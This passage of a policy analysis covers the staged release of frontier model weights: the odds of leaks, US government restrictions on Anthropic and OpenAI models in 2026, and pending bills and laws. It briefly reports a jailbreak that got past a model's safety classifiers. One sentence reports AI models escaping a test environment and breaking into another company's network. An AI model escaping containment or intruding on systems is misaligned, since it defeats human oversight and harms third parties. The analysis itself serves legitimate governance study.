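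A regulator could avoid this by deciding each case individually and lifting the restriction only for the exact version that leaked. Mistral's leak involved a compressed copy of an old model, so it would not have justified releasing a newer one. Vetted defenders could get access immediately, while the developer waited for the regulator's decision before publishing.

A rule that holds the developer responsible is harder to design. The senators argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, because it had so few protections, and asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a restricted environment instead. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for any leak, however careful it had been. This rule is simple to apply, but developers could most easily avoid liability by giving no researchers access, and then nobody outside the company would examine the model before release.

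A duty to take specified precautions would be better. The statute could limit how many people hold copies, require a distinct watermark in each copy, and reserve the controlled environment for the riskiest models. Developers would also have to report leaks quickly, and this requirement could build on the incident reporting in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. A developer that met these requirements would not be liable if a recipient leaked the model, but one that approved nearly everyone who filled out a form would be.

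Recipients need a reason to be careful too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that licence terms are often hard to enforce, and cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit prohibition. Suing an anonymous leaker in another country is unlikely to work any better. UK Biobank's practice of banning whole institutions is more promising, because a hospital or university that wants future access has a reason to supervise its own staff. Careful researchers also have an interest in seeing careless ones excluded, because leaks can make future releases harder. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that the LLaMA leak would have this effect.

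### Whether one leak ends the scheme

A leak ends only the remaining delay for one model. The Stable Diffusion leak shortened the delay by a few days, and Mistral's leak did not expose its newer models. Critics can argue that leaks still make staging pointless because no law can make public weights secret again, but a legal duty to stage releases would still apply to the next model. Meta dropped its gate for Llama 2 when no law required it to keep one.

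The arithmetic also supports this reply. At the illustrative rate of 0.05%, the weights have a 45% chance of leaking during a six-month stage with 200 recipients. But they would stay closed for about four and a half months on average, because some leaks would come late and many stages would have none. If the purpose is to give researchers and defenders time, they would get three-quarters of the planned time on average. With 1,000 recipients, the average falls to less than two months.

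The reply is weaker when a model has leaked or been released with open weights in another country, because either can undermine the case for holding back models of similar ability. A leak matters most when the model is among the most capable, and much less when it is old.

In the other situation, the model should stay closed indefinitely, so delaying a leak is not enough. At the same illustrative rate, the chance that at least one recipient leaks the model within three years is 97% with 200 recipients and 30% with only 20. The law should not allow restricted download for such a model, however carefully the developer chooses the researchers.

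## How the US government came to stage releases in 2026

Until 2026, the companies that staged a release also decided when each stage ended. Between April and August of that year, US officials began to share that decision for the most capable American models, and twice in June they largely took it over. Congress had passed no law directing them to do this. They used an export-control letter against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI, and both companies complied.

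### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic imposed the first restriction voluntarily. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. It published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) and briefed the US and UK governments, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

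Anthropic gave access through a programme meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model only through an API or a cloud service.

Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. The restricted stage had therefore given defenders a concrete benefit, which no one could show for GPT-2. But Anthropic added that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now took longer than finding them. A delay long enough for defenders to search their software may still be too short for them to repair it.

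Officials first tried to limit the number of partners in late April. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It feared misuse and worried that more users would leave too little computing power for the government's own work with the model, which the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. The worry about computing power had little to do with safety, and it shows that an official who helps decide who gets a model may also work for one of its customers.

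On 2 June, after what it called several weeks of collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as in the plan officials had opposed. It didn't say what had changed. It said a general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and admitted that to its knowledge no developer had built them yet. One week later it released a Mythos-class model to the public with safeguards it considered strong enough. The change was less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before, but the company itself had both set the condition for general release and decided that it had been met.

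### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had been due to sign a broader draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns.

The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for staged release. It works as follows:

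- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber abilities.
- The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and no test for ending it. It is also limited to cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify on the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's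 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that further gaps could open if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

The White House presented the order as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to what it called the Biden administration's top-down approach. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority to require a licence. Section 5 says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. It also preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

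### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury Secretary.

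After that call, on Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, Fortune (2026) reported. The department's order reached the company at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

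The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad. If Just Security is right, the government imposed an actual licence requirement ten days after an earlier order said it was not creating one.

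The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June and how serious the jailbreak was. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Lawfare reported that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

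Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. On this evidence, the jailbreak's marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond what other tools already allowed, was close to zero. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and covers only the tasks in the report. Officials may have feared that the same trick would work on more dangerous tasks.

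The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" on the risks. He did not mention Fable, and it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first because the government was choosing between groups of users, not between models. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

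By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for cyber defence. If the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic maintained, users got these drawbacks for little added safety.

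Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. It also proposed a jailbreak rating scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. Officials could have used something like this on 12 June. A jailbreak that revealed only what older models would do would score low on the first measure, and both sides could have tested that before anyone switched off the models.

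### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted the company to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

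Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The two descriptions leave open whether officials merely received a list of partners, which would be something like a notice duty, or could also strike names off it, which would be closer to a licence.

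GPT-5.6 did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under OpenAI's own standards. In tests, it found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. It also objected to the government's role, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

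CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the government's "green light", and two days later the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone. A White House official disputed the wording in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

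### An unpublished framework

The framework that the June order called for was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials went through it with staff from large technology companies.

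Most of what the public knows about the review comes from people who spoke anonymously. The review covers closed American models with "state of the art" cyber abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American press coverage. Companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify.

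In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read it were large, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that expects its next model to come near the threshold would have to guess where the threshold is. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

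The government has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking benchmark secret. If it published the benchmark, developers could train their models to look weaker on it, and attackers might learn from the tasks. But those reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret too. Officials could publish the deadlines, the name of the agency that decides and the way to contest a decision without revealing any test questions.

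### Whether this amounted to licensing

| Step | Who decided | Legal authority | Test for wider access | Time | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic, with officials objecting to one expansion | None needed | Safeguards that Anthropic judged strong enough | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | System card |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Probably the 2018 export law | None published | 14 days for some partners, 18 for everyone | Anthropic's account, but not the order |
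| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None cited | None published | 13 days | OpenAI's announcement and system card |
| August framework | The NSA sets the threshold, and developers choose whether to take part | Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmark for coverage, no known test for release | Up to 30 days before partners get access | The order, but not the framework |

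Critics argue that these steps add up to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created one. It argues that after 12 June every developer knew what could happen to a company that refused a request, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary "in name only". It also warns that a president could abuse secret rules by holding back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own, or by giving one political party early access before an election.

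Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked for the standards, the legal authority and the names of the agencies responsible, and asked that companies be able to present evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability, and on what authority officials had told a company to change its model. Their main worry was that customers who can lose an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one, and they noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. The share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices, but the worry is plausible, since an 18-day outage would be serious for any business that had built its software on Fable.

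In its formal defence, the administration says it never required permission. That is true for OpenAI, which received a request it could in theory have refused, but not for Anthropic, which received an order and then a letter naming who could regain access to the model. The White House official also cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing, but the order only declines to authorise such licensing.

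The restriction is easier to defend on practical grounds, because officials acted within hours of a credible company's warning about a model with serious hacking abilities. The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's network. A statute that required notice and a hearing before any restriction would have been too slow if the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks said. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules, one-off private letters may be the only tool the Commerce Department has.

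The two sides disagree less than the word "licensing" suggests. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could meet most of these demands by allowing an emergency halt that expires after a week or two unless officials give the developer their evidence and a neutral body accepts it. A review that short would have been feasible in the Anthropic dispute, which was about a few vulnerabilities that engineers could check on other models.

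### The exemption for open weights

The August framework does not cover open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Other reports, including *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), describe a narrower exemption, only for models made by US companies. One argument for the exemption is that open models did not yet match the best closed ones, so testing them was less urgent. Xinhua reported that the government might review open models later if their abilities improved sharply. But a review would be useful only if it took place before the model was published.

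Everything the government did in June depended on the developer still controlling the model. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, it would already have lost that control when the letter of 12 June arrived.

Open weights would also have changed the tests. Officials and Anthropic argued about whether Fable's safeguards held, and CAISI examined those safeguards. That question hardly matters for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. Officials would have had to ask what the model could do without them and decide before publication whether that was acceptable. They have not had to do this for any American model under the framework. In October, Meta alone judged whether Muse Spark Open was safe enough to publish.

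## What bills and laws say about releasing weights

Meta could decide for itself to publish Muse Spark Open because no American law gave that decision to anyone else. Several bills in Congress would give officials more power over the most capable models, and three states and the European Union already have laws that cover such models. Their effect on staged release depends on whether they treat publishing the weights of a model that is already online as a new event. If they don't, a developer that has met the requirements for hosted access can take the irreversible step of publishing the weights without any further duty.

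The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly mentions the release of weights. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It developed from a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. That draft included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act relies on published reports, outside verifiers and emergency orders, under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

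### Four provisions in the July text

The first provision that matters for staging is the definition of "deploy", which matches California's and excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer can therefore let outsiders, including researchers, test a model without triggering the reporting duty.

The exclusion depends on the purpose of the access, not its form. A developer could send the weights to 200 evaluators, and the law would treat this the same as letting them work in a controlled environment, although sending the weights carries a much higher risk of a leak. Anthropic's Glasswing partners would probably fall outside the exclusion, because they used Mythos to search their own software for flaws.

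The bill has a separate rule for cases like Glasswing, where a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer can send its report privately to the Under Secretary and publish it later, when the model first reaches users without those obligations. The July text therefore already has something like a sequence, with no report for evaluation, a private report for a confidential deployment, and a public report for a general one, though a developer can still go straight to general deployment.

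The second provision defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new fine-tuning capability, a new feature, or "releasing a model weight". This closes the gap in California's law, which might not require a second report when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already hosts.

Under this fix, however, a change counts only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that publishing an older or weaker model does not require one. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria, and could close this gap by counting any publication of a frontier model's weights as a qualifying change.

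Under the third provision, the developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report covers matters such as intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and their results, and the role of any outside testers. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify the redactions and send the Under Secretary a full copy. The developer can release the weights at the same time as the report, and nobody has to read or approve the report first.

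The report's contents also depend on the developer's size. Every developer of a frontier model (defined in the bill, as in California's law, by the number of operations used in training) has to publish a report. But the risk assessments in it come from a safety framework, which only "large" developers need. These are companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A smaller company could publish a report that lists the model's languages and intended uses but contains no risk assessment.

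Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which assesses their safety practices continuously and reports at least every six months. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including "after" a substantial modification. An assessment at that point is soon enough for a new feature on a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw, but too late for published weights. The Under Secretary could order the assessment earlier, but only if someone had disclosed the plan to publish.

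The fourth provision lets the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders. An order can restrict a model for particular people or purposes, or "through particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could therefore forbid the developer to publish the weights while leaving a hosted service running. An order can also depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards in place. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, so officials would have to write an advancement test for that specific model.

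### How far an emergency order could hold back weights

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it for further periods of up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

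To issue a final order, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definitions make this standard easier to meet than it sounds. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the harm itself could be a year away. On this reading, the Secretary could stop a planned publication because criminals would probably misuse the model eventually, although a developer would surely argue in court that Congress meant something narrower.

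The bill is also unclear about whether to take into account what other models can already do. It counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests that a comparable open-weight model already online would count in the developer's favour. But a separate exclusion for information available elsewhere applies only if the source is "other than a foundation model". The two clauses imply different baselines for marginal risk, and a regulator would need to choose one before assessing almost any open-weight release.

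An order would be much weaker if it came after the weights were published. An order on a model covers fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of it, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A hosting site that worked with the developer might have to take the files down, but a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

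The bill would also replace the improvised methods of June 2026 by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, officials could not have used an export-control letter against Anthropic on that ground. They could still have acted within hours, because the Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. But they would have had to tell Anthropic what would end the restriction and, if it asked for a hearing, give it their reasons and the information they relied on. Courts could not review a provisional order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

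### The November revision

Trahan outlined a new version of the bill on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves and makes the bill a federal minimum that states may exceed.

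*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three newest bills, reports that the revised bill keeps independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, and still sets no binding federal safety standards. So the third and fourth provisions seem to have survived in substance, which would mean that developers still need no approval and officials can still intervene. Neither article reports a change to the definitions of "deploy" and "substantial modification" or to the "channels of access" wording. Both articles are short summaries, however, so the July text is a good but not certain guide to these details.

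The change on state law could matter more for staged release than anything in the definitions. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing category included any requirement to obtain approval "as a condition of" releasing a model, so a state could not have required a developer to pass an outside assessment before publishing weights.

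Under the earlier version of the bill, a state might still have been able to impose a fixed delay, since a waiting period involves no disclosure, audit or incident report. Oddly, the state could then have delayed a release without being able to ask what anyone had learned during the delay. The revised bill would let states impose the delay and ask for that information.

### Bills that require testing or approval

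Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verifiers do the testing. They write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach exempts American open-weight models, so the Act would go further if it covered them.

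How such a licence would stage release depends on what the government approves. If it approves a *model*, a developer could get permission for a hosted service with strong filters and later publish the weights under the same permission. If it approves a particular *form of release*, the developer would have to apply again before publishing the weights, and officials could judge the model without its filters. A licensing law needs to specify which of these it requires. The second option would start a new stage at the point where access becomes irreversible.

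The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further than MONITOR on testing. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs' office, Maloy said companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

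Early testing would solve a problem that the FRONTIER Act leaves open, because officials already inside a company would probably hear of a plan to publish weights well before the release. They would still need to test the model without its safeguards.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If that liability extended to copies run by strangers, it could discourage open-weight releases more than any waiting period, because developers would be paying for conduct they couldn't see or stop. A developer of hosted models would have far more control over its liability.

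Under SAFE, the Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Meta took about six months to go from a private preview to open weights, so several generations of models could reach the public before those measures begin. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

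In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

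Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Companies would have to cooperate with the tests but not pass them, so the bill sets a condition for release but no standard a model must meet to move to the next stage. "Deploy" covers any release, sale or access outside the developer's custody, so the bill treats an API and a public download alike. It mentions weights as something the department can demand to see, along with code and training data.

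### From licensing to monitoring in 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the American proposal that most resembled staged release, a framework for preventing AI from helping people build biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Developers would have needed a licence to deploy a frontier model, and the licence could have determined how widely they shared it. Low-risk models might have qualified for open release, while riskier ones might have been restricted to vetted customers or limited public use.

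This is a stage boundary based on risk, but the framework did not describe how a model might later move between tiers. Developers whose models qualified only for release to vetted customers would want to know what new evidence could change that and how soon they could reapply.

The senators put their ideas into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which they introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024 with Senator Maggie Hassan. The bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. It expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

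President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government not to restrict them for now. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence on risks, evaluate it against indicators chosen in advance, and act if the risks became serious enough.

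The NTIA's advice was sensible for 2024, but it still called for government action. To follow it, officials would need to test open models early, or at least know which releases are coming, but the voluntary framework of August 2026 exempts American open models.

### Laws already in force or enacted

The state laws rely on disclosure, and California's officials cannot order a developer to delay a release. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois also leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer.

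California may soon strengthen its law. According to Hashim and colleagues, a report that Governor Newsom commissioned, published on 18 November 2026, recommended emergency shutdown powers for the state and independent monitors at AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January. Like the federal emergency order, a shutdown power would do little about weights that were already public.

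The European Union's AI Act has lighter rules for open general-purpose models below the level it calls systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, so a research-only licence would not qualify. The exemption gives developers a small incentive to publish weights.

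That exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them, whether the weights are open or closed. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the Act's computing threshold. This notice can be due during training, long before any release. According to the Act's preamble, early notice matters for open models because measures to make them comply may be harder to carry out after release. The FRONTIER Act does not require such early notice.

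The Act does not, however, treat publishing weights as a separate legal step. A model goes "on the market" when its developer first makes it available in the EU, whether through an API, a download or some other route. If the developer hosts the model first, publishing the weights later is not a new market entry. The later release is covered by the continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, which the Code of Practice explains in more detail. Meta, which makes the best-known American open-weight models, declined to sign the Code in 2025 and so did not commit to its passage on holding back parameters, though the Act still applies to the company.

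| Instrument | Notice | Assessment | Approval before release | Power to halt | Treatment of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text and November revision | Public report before or at release (July text) | Independent verifiers for the biggest developers (July text) | No | Yes, by emergency order | Release is an example of a substantial modification (July text) |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Through the approval process | Independent verifiers | Yes | Yes | No separate rule reported |
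| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Through testing before deployment | Government evaluators | Models must meet government standards | Yes | No separate rule reported |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Through a compulsory testing programme | Department of Energy | No, but developers must take part | Only against developers that do not take part | Same as other access; officials can demand to see them |
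| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024, and its framework | Before training (framework) | Federal oversight body | Licence (framework) | By refusing a licence (framework) | Open release possible for low-risk models (framework) |
| California, in force | Public report before or at deployment | By the developer | No | No | Same as other deployment |
| New York, enacted | Public disclosure | By the developer | No | No | Same as other deployment |
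| Illinois, from January 2027 | Public disclosure | Under the developer's safety framework | No | No | Large developers must protect them from theft |
| EU AI Act, in force | To the Commission, possibly during training | By the developer, for systemic-risk models | No | Yes, including recall | Lighter duties below systemic risk, equal duties above it |

### A clause that would turn reporting into staging

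The FRONTIER Act already identifies the release of weights, requires a report on it and creates an official who could review that report. A staging duty would require the report and review to come before the release. The smallest amendment would change "before, or concurrently with" to "at least 45 days before" when a modification is a release of weights. Officials and outside researchers would then have time to read the evidence, but the developer could still release the weights after 45 days, regardless of what they found.

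A fuller version, in plain words, might read as follows. The periods are only illustrative.

1. A developer may not offer a frontier model's weights for public download until the public has been able to use that same version for at least 60 days through a service that the developer or its contractor controls.
2. At least 45 days before the download opens, the developer must publish its report on the model, including tests of what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.
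3. Before those 45 days end, the Under Secretary may postpone the download by finding in writing that the benefits of publication do not outweigh the catastrophic risk. The finding must state what evidence would reverse it. It expires after 90 days unless the Under Secretary makes a new one, and the developer may demand a hearing.
4. If the Under Secretary makes no finding in time, the developer may publish.
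5. The developer may give the weights to named evaluators earlier if each of them meets federal security rules.

Most of this comes from the July bill. The comparison of benefits and risks is from its definition of acceptable risk mitigation, and the 90-day limit and the hearing are from its rules for emergency orders. The words "that same version" prevent a developer from hosting one version and releasing the weights of another, as Meta did when it hosted Muse Spark 1.1 for the public and then released the weights of 1.2.

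Without the third line, the law would impose a fixed delay. If the fourth line treated the government's silence as a refusal, it would be a licensing law. As drafted, the law puts the burden of acting on the government, though a court would still have to decide whether even this much delay is constitutional.

Congress would have to change two other parts of the bill. It would need to remove the condition that a release "necessitates" an assessment, or developers could decide for themselves that the clause did not apply. It would also need to change the penalty. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million for each day a reporting violation continues, and a developer that failed to publish a report can end the violation by publishing it. A developer that released weights too early would have no similar way to end the violation, and a court might count it as lasting a single day. A company worth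 hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay $1 million to launch early, so the fine would have to reflect the company's size or the length of the delay it skipped.

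## Whether a government may lawfully delay publication of weights

In the United States, a developer who had to wait before publishing a model's weights would probably sue under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A court would have to decide whether weights are speech. If they are, it would ask whether the wait is a safety rule that happens to burden speech or a prior restraint, which is a government order that stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Even a prior restraint can be lawful if the government follows the procedures the Supreme Court set out in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. No court appears to have answered any of these questions for model weights, so both sides argue from cases about software, films and newspapers.

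### Whether weights are speech

The closest cases date from the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint.

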